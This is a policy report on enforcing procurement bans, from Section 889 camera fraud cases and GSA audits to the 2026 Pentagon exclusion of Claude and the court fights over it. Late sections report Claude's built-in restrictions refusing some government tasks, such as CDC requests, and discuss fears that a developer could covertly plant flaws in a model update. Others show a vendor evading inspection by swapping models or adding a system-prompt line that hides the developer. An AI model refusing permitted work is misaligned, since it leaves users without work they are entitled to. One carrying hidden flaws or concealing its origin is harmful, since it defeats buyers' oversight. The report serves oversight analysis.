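In January 2022, the Office of Senator Rubio (2022) published a letter to the head of GSA that cited new articles by IPVM and TechCrunch about Lorex. According to the letter, agencies kept buying Dahua products through GSA's online shop until May 2021, nearly two years after Part A took effect.

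The ban also covers state and local purchases made with federal grants. WBJB's *Toms River Man Charged With Selling Banned Cameras to Law Enforcement* (2024) reports that in January 2024 prosecutors charged the chief executive of Packetalk, a New Jersey company that sold cameras to police departments and prosecutors' offices. SecurityInfoWatch's *New Jersey man indicted for selling banned Chinese cameras* dates the sales from mid-2019 through 2022. They came to at least $35 million, including more than $15 million in federal money, according to the complaint described in 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras*. The complaint includes emails in which the chief executive asked Dahua's staff to change the cameras' branding and colors. A 404 Media reporter matched one of the cameras to a product on Dahua's public website. About a year after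 the FBI began investigating Packetalk, the state attorney general's office recognized the company as a certified vendor of license plate readers.

These are allegations. The chief executive told the FBI that the cameras were only "shells" and that he believed they complied because they ran Packetalk's software rather than Dahua's. A vendor selling a derivative of a Chinese model could make a similar argument. A purchasing authority that bans a developer's models, as several have done with the Chinese company DeepSeek, has to specify whether the ban covers derivatives.

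### The Aventura prosecution

Aventura Technologies, a Long Island company, claimed to manufacture security equipment there but imported most of it from China. It had sold through GSA since 2006. The IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024) reports more than $112 million in sales between 2008 and November 2019, including over $20 million in federal contracts. Nearly all of this happened before Section 889 took effect, and the main offense was lying about the country of origin, which older purchasing laws also regulate.

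In August 2018 an Air Force service member noticed Chinese characters on the screen of a body camera, one of 25 that Aventura had sold to the service. A specialist downloaded the camera's firmware, the software built into the device, and found the logos of the US Air Force, a Chinese manufacturer and China's Ministry of Public Security. Someone had saved all three logos with the same program on a computer set to a Chinese time zone, so the manufacturer had apparently known who the customer was.

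Customs officers then intercepted shipments from China, secretly marked the contents and sent them on. In March 2019 the Navy ordered a $13,500 night-vision camera that Aventura had listed as American-made. In April officers found a matching camera in a shipment from China and marked it. Two weeks later it arrived at a submarine base in Connecticut. They did the same with turnstiles that the Department of Energy had ordered for about $156,000. When the crates reached Tennessee, somebody had peeled off the Chinese shipping labels, leaving traces of paper and glue.

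Ordinary records supported the same conclusion. In *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, FBI agent Lipcic (2019) reported that the records showed no imports of circuit boards or solder, which a company assembling electronics would need, and no payments to component makers. In 2018, Aventura had told its disability insurer that it employed 33 people, and it identified none of them as working in manufacturing. The customs service held the import records all along, but a Navy purchasing officer had no routine reason to ask for them.

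Aventura's managers worked hard to remove traces of its suppliers from the equipment. In 2018 the man who actually ran the company, though his wife held the title of chief executive, complained to one Chinese supplier that its initials were on the circuit boards. He said he had lost several potential customers over similar marks from another manufacturer, and the supplier agreed to remove the initials. A different supplier's name appeared in readable text in the traffic between the server and its users, and one customer had found the name in the operating system of a sample. An employee of that supplier replied that the text in the traffic could not be changed.

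Some private buyers caught Aventura before they paid by examining a sample. The company held its GSA contracts for about thirteen years. Prosecutors brought charges in November 2019, and the company pleaded guilty in March 2024, agreeing to dissolve itself and forfeit more than $3 million in assets. All seven people charged also pleaded guilty.

### Prohibited items in GSA's catalog

GSA negotiates long-term contracts, known as schedules, that let any federal agency order at agreed prices. The schedules cover nearly 64 million products and services, many of them sold in an online shop called GSA Advantage. The GSA Office of Inspector General audited this catalog in *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023), which is the closest thing to a measure of how well the screening works. The audit covers the five companies in Section 889 and Kaspersky,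 a Russian antivirus maker that Congress had banned a year before it passed Section 889.

GSA relied mainly on contractors' attestations and on a program called Robomod, which searched the shop for keywords about once a quarter. Specialists checked each item Robomod flagged. If they found it prohibited, GSA hid it from shoppers and drew up a contract change to remove it. In nine rounds between November 2018 and February 2022, Robomod flagged 2,787 items, of which 32, or about one in 90, were prohibited. Some of the others were accessories for banned products. These accessories are lawful, but GSA wanted them out of the catalog too. With so many lawful listings, most flags will be false alarms even if the program wrongly flags only a very small share of them.

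The 32 items came from 23 contracts, and in all 23 the contractor had attested that it neither provided nor used prohibited items.

The auditors then examined 34 contracts themselves. Four of them (12 percent) still had prohibited items on their price lists, and Robomod had already caught the items in two of those cases. Hiding a product in the online shop did not remove it from the contractor's own price list, from which agencies could also order. One contractor's list kept banned antivirus software until March 2023, more than two years after GSA first issued a change to remove it. The auditors had chosen the contracts because they looked suspicious, including three picked after an online news article linked the products to a Dahua subsidiary. The 12 percent rate therefore cannot be generalized to all schedules.

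Robomod missed ten of the 32 prohibited items when they returned to the shop under slightly different part numbers. It recognized known items by an identifier that GSA assigned to each part number, so it treated an item as new if a few letters had been added to its number. GSA could not tell whether anyone had changed the numbers on purpose. On further review, an official said that only two of the ten still contained prohibited software. Part numbers did not show which software a product contained, so if the official is right, checking them could flag a product that had become acceptable and miss one that had not.

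Auditors later found the same kind of disorder in GSA's pricing systems, where inconsistent manufacturer names and part numbers made prices hard to compare (Jamison, 2026, *GSA Watchdog Flags FAS Product Data Gaps Affecting Price Systems*). The audit did not look for banned products, but a keyword search for them depends on the same names and numbers.

The named companies had more than 400 known subsidiaries and affiliates. The ban had covered these since August 2019, but GSA had no procedure for finding their products until February 2022. GSA also had no process for telling agencies that they had bought a prohibited item, and it did not track which agencies had. An agency could therefore keep using a banned device after GSA had identified the product and hidden it from other shoppers.

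GSA made a similar mistake in its own purchasing in 2022, when it bought 150 Chinese-made videoconference cameras in breach of a trade law rather than Section 889. MeriTalk reports that a GSA employee worried about the cameras contacted the inspector general later that year. The resulting audit found that staff had justified the purchase with "egregiously flawed" information. GSA's deputy inspector general presented both audits to a House subcommittee in February 2024 (Erickson, 2024).

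The delays and the people who first raised the alarm varied a good deal:

| Purchase or listing | Start | Earliest known discovery | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aventura's relabeled imports | 2006 | August 2018 | Air Force service member |
| Packetalk's cameras (alleged) | Mid-2019 | About late 2022 | FBI |
| Products of the banned companies' subsidiaries | August 2019, when the ban began | 2021 to early 2022 | Journalists, then GSA |
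| Air Force's Lorex cameras | May 2020 | July 2021 | IPVM and The Intercept |
| Army's Amcrest recorder | September 2020 | July 2021 | IPVM and The Intercept |
| GSA's videoconference cameras | 2022 | Later in 2022 | GSA employee |

The table can include only breaches that somebody found, and there may be many others. The sellers' attestations exposed none of the listed breaches. People found them by examining a product, searching records or talking to an investigator.

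### The Covered List and the parts inside a device

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize most radio-emitting devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. It also keeps the Covered List, which names equipment and services that Congress or certain security authorities have judged an unacceptable risk. Under a November 2022 order, the FCC refuses to authorize new equipment on the list. The refusal affects the whole American market, so private buyers benefit too.

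For three years the refusal applied mainly to whole devices. A listed company could not get a new camera authorized, but another manufacturer could use the listed company's parts in its own camera. In October 2025 the FCC (2025) voted to close part of this gap by extending the ban to modular transmitters. The law firm Covington (2025) describes these as self-contained radio transmitters, and manufacturers can buy them and build them into other products. The same order created a process for stopping further imports and sales of previously authorized devices, though owners may keep using them. It also clarified the term "produced by" so that a listed company could not avoid the ban through rebranding or partial manufacturing. The order took effect on December 26, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

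In July 2026, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended the ban much further, to "logic-bearing hardware components", roughly the parts that process data. If the FCC would refuse a router made by a listed company, it will now also refuse anyone else's router that contains that company's processor. The rule does not cover housings, cables, simple resistors or bare motors. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* notes that the FCC previously had no way to keep listed companies' logic-bearing components out of other companies' devices.

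This is the closest hardware parallel to a ban on embedded models, and the FCC's reasoning applies well to models. It argued that a compromised chip can subvert the device that contains it and that the end user can't inspect the chip. The manufacturer chose its suppliers and can find out what they delivered, so it should bear the cost of checking. Likewise, the claims vendor should bear the cost of checking the model in its product, because it chose the model's supplier and the caseworker can't inspect the model.

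Manufacturers objected that the category was vague and that tracing every part would be unworkable. The FCC answered the first objection by adapting a definition from its existing rules. In response to the second, it pointed to hardware bills of materials, which list a device's components and which many companies already keep, and asked for comments on whether to require them for hardware and software. An AI product could have a similar list naming the base model, its version, its developer and the host. The vendor would still write the list itself, but if the product used a DeepSeek model, the vendor would have to disclose that or lie, rather than just leave it out.

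The FCC declined to ban listed companies' software and firmware, citing a lack of support in the comments it had received and "the challenges with enforcement and oversight", but it kept the question open. It also explained that naming a *service* on the Covered List has no effect on equipment authorization. The component rule would therefore not cover the claims vendor's language model, both because the model is software and because the vendor receives it as a service.

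The FCC has also had to relax a ban on changing equipment. Its 2025 order prohibited modifications to covered equipment, including devices authorized before they joined the list. In December 2025 and March 2026, the FCC added foreign-made drones and routers to the list, with some exceptions. The prohibition would then have blocked security updates for equipment already in people's homes, so the FCC waived it for software updates, and those waivers now run into 2029. From May 2026 it also let some companies change the hardware in authorized consumer routers for a year, because parts were in short supply. A ban on all changes to a language model would likewise block urgent fixes.

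### What the bans cost

The agencies that wrote the Part B rule estimated that it would cost industry at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. They estimated the government's own costs at $11 billion in the first year and $2.2 billion in each later year. The agencies acknowledged that all of these figures are very rough.

Nearly all of the estimated $12 billion first-year cost to industry was for filling in the representation. The agencies assumed that 102,792 contractors would each submit 378 representations a year, at three hours each and $94.76 an hour, which comes to about $11 billion. Most of the rest was for reading the rule and training staff. The estimate did not include the cost of removing and replacing equipment. It also left out the reasonable inquiry into whether the representations were true, because the agencies had no reliable data on how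 companies would carry it out.

The government soon changed the procedure with a second interim rule, described in *Section 889 Second Interim Rule to Require Annual Part B Compliance Certification*. Under this rule, a company makes the Part B representation once a year, and only those that report covered equipment have to answer again for each offer. If all 387,967 vendors then registered with the government spent three hours a year on it at the same wage, the cost would be about $110 million, or one percent of the original figure. For a camera, an annual statement probably works almost as well as a statement with each offer, but for a language model it could be out of date within weeks.

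Replacement costs are clearer in a separate program for telephone and internet carriers, often called "rip and replace". Many small rural carriers had built their networks with cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress told them to remove it and in December 2020 appropriated $1.9 billion to reimburse them. In 2022 the FCC calculated that it would need $4.98 billion to pay all the costs it considered reasonable. That was $3.08 billion more than Congress had appropriated, so the FCC could at first promise carriers only about 40 cents on the dollar.

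The shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it from an auction of radio spectrum, which the FCC scheduled for June 2026. In 2025 the FCC was still granting carriers extra time. The equipment was on towers, some of them remote, and crews had to install and test the new network while customers kept using the old one. The expense in this program was in removing the equipment. Carriers had little trouble finding it, since they knew what they had bought and needed to list it to get paid.

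### Waivers

Section 889 let the head of an agency grant a contractor a one-time waiver from Part B, which had to expire by August 13, 2022. The contractor had to justify the extra time, give a full account of the covered equipment in its supply chain, and present a plan for phasing it out. The agency had to consult the Director of National Intelligence and notify Congress. The agencies that issued the rule expected the process to take at least a few weeks and noted that an agency in a hurry could choose another bidder.

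The Director of National Intelligence can also grant waivers in the interest of national security, with no expiry date in the statute. In August 2020, the Defense Department received a waiver that let it keep buying low-risk items until the end of September while contractors prepared.

A contractor asking an agency head for a waiver had to provide much better information than one that signed the ordinary representation, listing every category of banned equipment that a reasonable inquiry had found and every category of system containing it. A purchasing authority could offer an AI vendor the same bargain, allowing it several months to replace a noncompliant model in exchange for a complete account of where the model is running. The vendor would then have a reason to disclose something that the authority could hardly discover alone. The 2018 law on supply chain security takes a cruder approach,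 letting the government exclude a supplier by order.

### How far the comparison holds

IPVM could identify the Army's recorder without inspecting it in Walla Walla, because the purchase record gave a part number, and recorders sold under one part number usually contain the same hardware. GSA's audit found exceptions, but part numbers are still reliable enough for identifying cameras. The name of a hosted AI tool doesn't reliably identify the model behind it, because the provider can replace the model without telling customers.

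Physical products also keep traces that their sellers have trouble removing. Aventura's managers had to worry about initials on circuit boards, names in network traffic, logos in firmware and glue on crates. They missed some, and a specialist could still examine the Air Force's body cameras. With a hosted model, the corresponding evidence is on other companies' machines. The agency's network logs show that a claim file went to the vendor, but not where the vendor sent it next. If the model reveals its developer's name in an answer, the vendor can add a line to the system prompt telling it not to.

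A model an agency downloads and runs on its own servers is much more like a camera. The file stays in place until someone replaces it, and a technician can examine it. An agency that cares a lot about a model's origin has good reason to buy AI this way, although it must then pay for the hardware and staff.

The paperwork failures would carry over to hosted models almost unchanged, because none of them depended on the equipment being physical. The Army's buyers only looked for two company names on a list, GSA searched for keywords, and contractors attested to things they had no information about. A vendor could get a Chinese model past the same checks by selling it under an American brand, and the buyer would have no physical parts, such as screws, that might later reveal its origin.

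AI models are easier to replace than telecom equipment. A carrier had to send a crew to every tower with a new radio, but the claims vendor can switch models by changing a setting, and every caseworker has the replacement the same day. The agency would still need to test the new summaries, and the vendor might have to rewrite its prompts. A vendor could also deceive an assessor by switching to a different model for the length of an inspection, which Aventura could not do with its Chinese cameras.

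## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its supply chain

In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, banned Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Unlike the telecom bans, which covered equipment that an inspector could take apart, this ban required the Department to look for Claude in classified military systems, in contractors' products and, on some readings of the rules, among the tools contractors used to write their software. The Department gave itself 180 days to finish and took about a month longer.

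### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The government vetted Anthropic several times, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and Claude received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025. A two-year agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. The Department identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

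In the fall of 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

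The Department said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). It objected to letting a supplier decide. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that both categories had considerable gray areas and called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

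On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

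### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth's formal letters to Anthropic, dated March 3, relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Department exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers information technology more generally, including when it is embedded in other products and services. The Department applied FASCSA only to its own purchases, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown. Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

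| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Purchases affected here | Defense purchases for national security systems | Defense purchases of information technology generally |
| What the contract clause requires | Mitigate supply chain risk | Monitor, inquire, report and plan |
| Court that heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
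| Ruling | Against the government, August 27 | For the government, September 25 |

FASCSA is the more useful law for finding an embedded model, because its contract clause requires contractors to search and applies to all subcontractors. A contractor must check SAM.gov, the government's website for registered vendors, at least every three months for new exclusion orders. If an order might affect its supply chain, the contractor must make a reasonable inquiry, which, as under Section 889, means searching the information it already has. If it finds that it supplied a barred product to the government or used one while performing the contract, it has three business days to tell the contracting officer and ten to report how it will mitigate the problem. It can also ask for a waiver for a particular program.

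It was unclear whether the Anthropic designation triggered these duties. In April, Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) reported that the government had issued no FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic. The Department had instead used section 4713 of title 41, the part of the act that lets an agency head restrict the agency's own purchases. A contractor that checked the website might therefore have found nothing about Claude. Mayer Brown still advised contractors to make the inquiry and report what they found, even if nobody had modified their contracts.

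### Blocking access and searching for dependencies

Civilian agencies began to act on the day of Trump's post, mostly by cutting off access to Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it offers to other agencies. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor.

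A firewall block stops an employee from opening Claude in a browser, but it doesn't stop a vendor's server from passing the employee's text to Claude, because that request never crosses the agency's network. If the benefits agency's claims tool had run on Claude, the caseworkers would have noticed no difference.

On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to understand their dependencies on Claude and look for alternatives. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Both instructions relied on people knowing whether their software used Claude. The district court blocked Trump's directive in a preliminary ruling on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's models on April 3, so some civilian agencies that had removed Claude could use it again within about five weeks.

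The Defense Department's order was broader and, because FASCSA remained in force, lasted longer. The Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and from the lists and markets through which staff buy technology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they were to do so "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. It dates the order to March 6, while the district court dates the memorandum to March 5. The prohibition covered all defense industry contracts, and officials were to write it into current and future ones.

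The Department also told the court about an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Such an audit covers only the copies of Claude that the Department knows about, so it cannot find a copy inside a product that nobody has declared.

### The certification demands of summer 2026

The Department asked its contractors to find those products. By mid-July, with seven weeks of the 180 days remaining, agencies and prime contractors were asking companies throughout the defense industry to identify Anthropic's products, remove them and certify that they no longer used them. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), published on July 15, calls the result a "confusing patchwork."

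Different offices within the same agency sent forms with different deadlines, scopes and wording. Some forms had only a checkbox to indicate whether the contractor "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in performing a contract. Mayer Brown saw one version worded so badly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

Prime contractors often sent their subcontractors longer questionnaires, which included questions about lower-tier vendors that are not on FedRAMP's forms. They asked whether Anthropic's technology powered anything the subcontractor delivered, and whether any lower-tier vendor used it in providing the subcontractor's product. They also asked whether the subcontractor planned to adopt it and how soon the subcontractor could remove it completely. A truthful answer to the question about deliverables would reveal an embedded model. But a subcontractor usually has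 to ask its vendors what they use, so the Department still received a chain of attestations.

Several prime contractors wrote their own certifications based on what their government customers had sent. One kind required a subcontractor either to certify a verified absence of Anthropic products or to declare its use of them and commit to full removal by a fixed date. Certifying absence required a comprehensive audit of the subcontractor's internal systems and lower-tier vendors, which goes well beyond a reasonable inquiry.

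Suppose a small mapping company sells the same software to two prime contractors, and its engineers use Claude only on an unrelated product for hikers. The first contractor asks whether the company uses Claude in performing the defense contract, and it can truthfully say no. The second asks it to certify that an audit found no Anthropic products on its internal systems, which it can't do. An official counting these answers would record one supplier without Claude and one with it, so the Department could not get an accurate inventory by adding up the forms.

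Many of the questionnaires ended with a certification of accuracy that cited the False Statements Act, a criminal law that can apply to false attestations. This gave companies a reason to check their systems before signing, but also to say as little as possible. Mayer Brown advised them to name the contract, product and systems they had reviewed, state their assumptions, and certify only what they had verified. That is sound legal advice, but a buyer that receives many answers, each with different limits, will have trouble finding the gaps between them.

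Mayer Brown reports that some requests also went to contractors whose contracts contained none of the relevant supply chain clauses. The firm advised contractors to document any added costs or delays from removing Claude, since they might be able to claim the money from the government.

### A model in the product and a model that wrote the code

A purchasing authority has to define what counts as having a model before it can search for one. The Department's lawyers partly answered this question in the district court. According to Wiley Rein, they said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. They also said the designation would not apply to work in which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

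FASCSA's clause is worded differently. It covers a barred product that a contractor provides to the government or uses during contract performance. Using such a product to write code for a deliverable seems to qualify. The FASCSA column in the table below is inferred from that wording, except for the entry on purely commercial use, which the government has acknowledged is allowed.

| How the contractor uses Claude | Section 3252, on the Justice Department's reading | FASCSA's clause |
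|---|---|---|
| The product sends text to Claude while soldiers use it | Covered in national security systems if Anthropic is a formal subcontractor | Covered |
| Engineers write the product's code with Claude | Not covered under a general license | Probably covered |
| Accountants use Claude on books that include defense work | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Staff use Claude only for commercial customers | Not covered | Not covered |

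The condition about formal subcontractors would have left a large gap. In the claims tool's supply chain, the model's developer has an agreement with the cloud host but none with the integrator or the vendor. If the Justice Department's statement applied literally to such a chain, section 3252 would not cover the embedded model, even though the tool could not work without it.

Code written with Claude is harder to detect, because the finished program runs without the model, sends it no data and contains none of its weights. Any evidence is in the contractor's subscription bills, account records and perhaps the notes that programmers attach to their changes. Trade associations told the district court that their members faced a compliance crisis and had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. A contractor that took the broad reading seriously would have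 to consider rewriting working software, and no inspection of the new version could confirm that a person had written it.

Whether such a rule is worth having depends on what the government fears. Code that Claude wrote last year creates no risk that Claude will refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The code matters a great deal if the government fears that Anthropic's models insert hidden flaws, but reviewing it would address that fear more directly than asking who wrote it.

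### Past the deadline

Claude was hardest to remove from military operations. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyzes military intelligence, had included Claude since 2024, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Within hours of Trump's announcement, the military was using Claude to select targets in Iran, and it went on to use Maven extensively in the offensive there. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (March 17, 2026) reported that the Department's chief digital and AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start the transition from the Anthropic products in use there.

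Parts of the military acted sooner. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude within Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

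The 180 days ended at the start of September. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, DefenseScoop). He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

According to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC story, the BBC reported on October 5 that the Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean account puts the delay at about two months, but it was closer to one counting from the end of the 180 days. It attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems and mentions Maven as one place where the military had used it. If Michael was right about Maven, other systems ran late, and he did not name them. A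 week later, Palantir's chief technology officer said that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon without any effect on operations, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

The Department has not explained the missed deadline (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026). The available evidence suggests that the delay came from replacing Claude rather than from finding it. The Department knew from the start that Claude was in Maven, and its officials talked about testing and installing other models. According to Scientific American, staff had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. One person the magazine interviewed said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes many months. No official appears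 to have described discovering Claude late in a product where nobody expected it.

That is weak evidence that no such products existed. Michael's 90 percent measures progress through the work the Department had identified. If a subcontractor had an undeclared scheduling tool that ran on Claude, the tool would not have been counted, and the figure could have reached 100 percent while the tool was still running. The October announcement has the same limit. The Department can know that it has turned off every copy it was aware of, but it still depends on the certifications for its contractors' products.

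The district court cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The reports may describe an authorized exception to the ban. If so, anyone checking for compliance would also need to know about the exceptions.

Employees could also use Claude at home. One US official told Vincent that with a personal subscription they could do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not describe bringing that work to the office, but if somebody did, a search of the Department's networks would find an ordinary document.

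Claude was also fairly easy to find. Anthropic does not release its weights, so a company that builds Claude into a product has to pay Anthropic or a cloud host for access, which leaves billing records. The ban was front-page news, and most contractors had no reason to conceal a product that had been acceptable in February. Amodei had offered several times to help the Department move to another vendor. A company that had secretly built a banned open-weight model into its product would have no such records and would have a strong incentive to answer the questionnaire falsely.

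The search also burdened companies outside its legal scope. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. It is easier for a company to certify that it doesn't use Claude at all than that it uses Claude only where permitted, so a vague rule leads cautious companies to do more than the law requires.

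### Two courts on the power to change a model

The two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, did not apply to Anthropic because the company had argued openly over contract terms. The Department had also skipped required steps. It never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered, and Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment himself. Lin noted that the Department remained free to choose another vendor.

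On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. He held that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority also found that the Department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Karen Henderson's dissent concerned the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she presumably read more narrowly than the majority.

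The courts also emphasized different stages at which a developer can influence a model. Lin focused on what Anthropic could do once the Department had a copy. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed copy of Claude is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Michael had warned in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions.

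The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic would "surreptitiously" change a model's behavior before delivering it. Unlike in a silent swap, the Department would know that it was getting a new model and would be wrong only about its behavior. Lin answered that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and that the Department decides when to deploy it. Before each deployment, the Department and outside cloud providers send the model questions that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. Lin added that many defense suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update.

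She based her conclusion on what the government failed to prove. The evidence shows the value of holding a fixed copy of the model, which the developer can't change after the Department's tests, but it doesn't establish how often those tests would catch a developer who was trying to hide something.

The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to what Anthropic does during training. The company deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. One such case was probably in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had treated that episode as a problem that Anthropic promptly worked to fix. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left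 the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin had found that Anthropic did nothing to stop that use and that Amodei had told the Department he did not object to it.

The majority did not require the Department to examine Claude's uses one by one. Its grounds apply to the whole model because the restrictions are in the weights and therefore present in every use, so the Department could not be sure in advance which task would run into one. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority also considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. A ban on a supplier is easier to check than a ban on certain uses, because the Department needs to know where the supplier's models are but does not need records of what people asked them to do.

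The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives the government more room to exclude suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

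On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA exclusion stands until the court acts, so defense contractors still have to keep Claude out of the work the exclusion covers.

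## Contract rules for language models in 2025 and 2026

The Defense Department had to look for Claude in products that it and its contractors were already using. Civilian agencies now ask some of the same questions before buying, under rules that OMB and GSA wrote in 2025 and 2026. GSA's standard clause also gives agencies some rights during a contract, including the right to test the product their staff actually use.

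### OMB's two memos

In April 2025 OMB issued memo M-25-22, which sets general rules for buying AI and replaces the 2024 memo that let agencies ask for training logs. In December it added M-26-04, which carries out the July executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to write two "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts for LLMs.

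The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

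The memo applies to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems and models that an agency obtains under a free open-source license, though OMB still wants agencies to vet those models. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. New solicitations must include terms on the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, no later than before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

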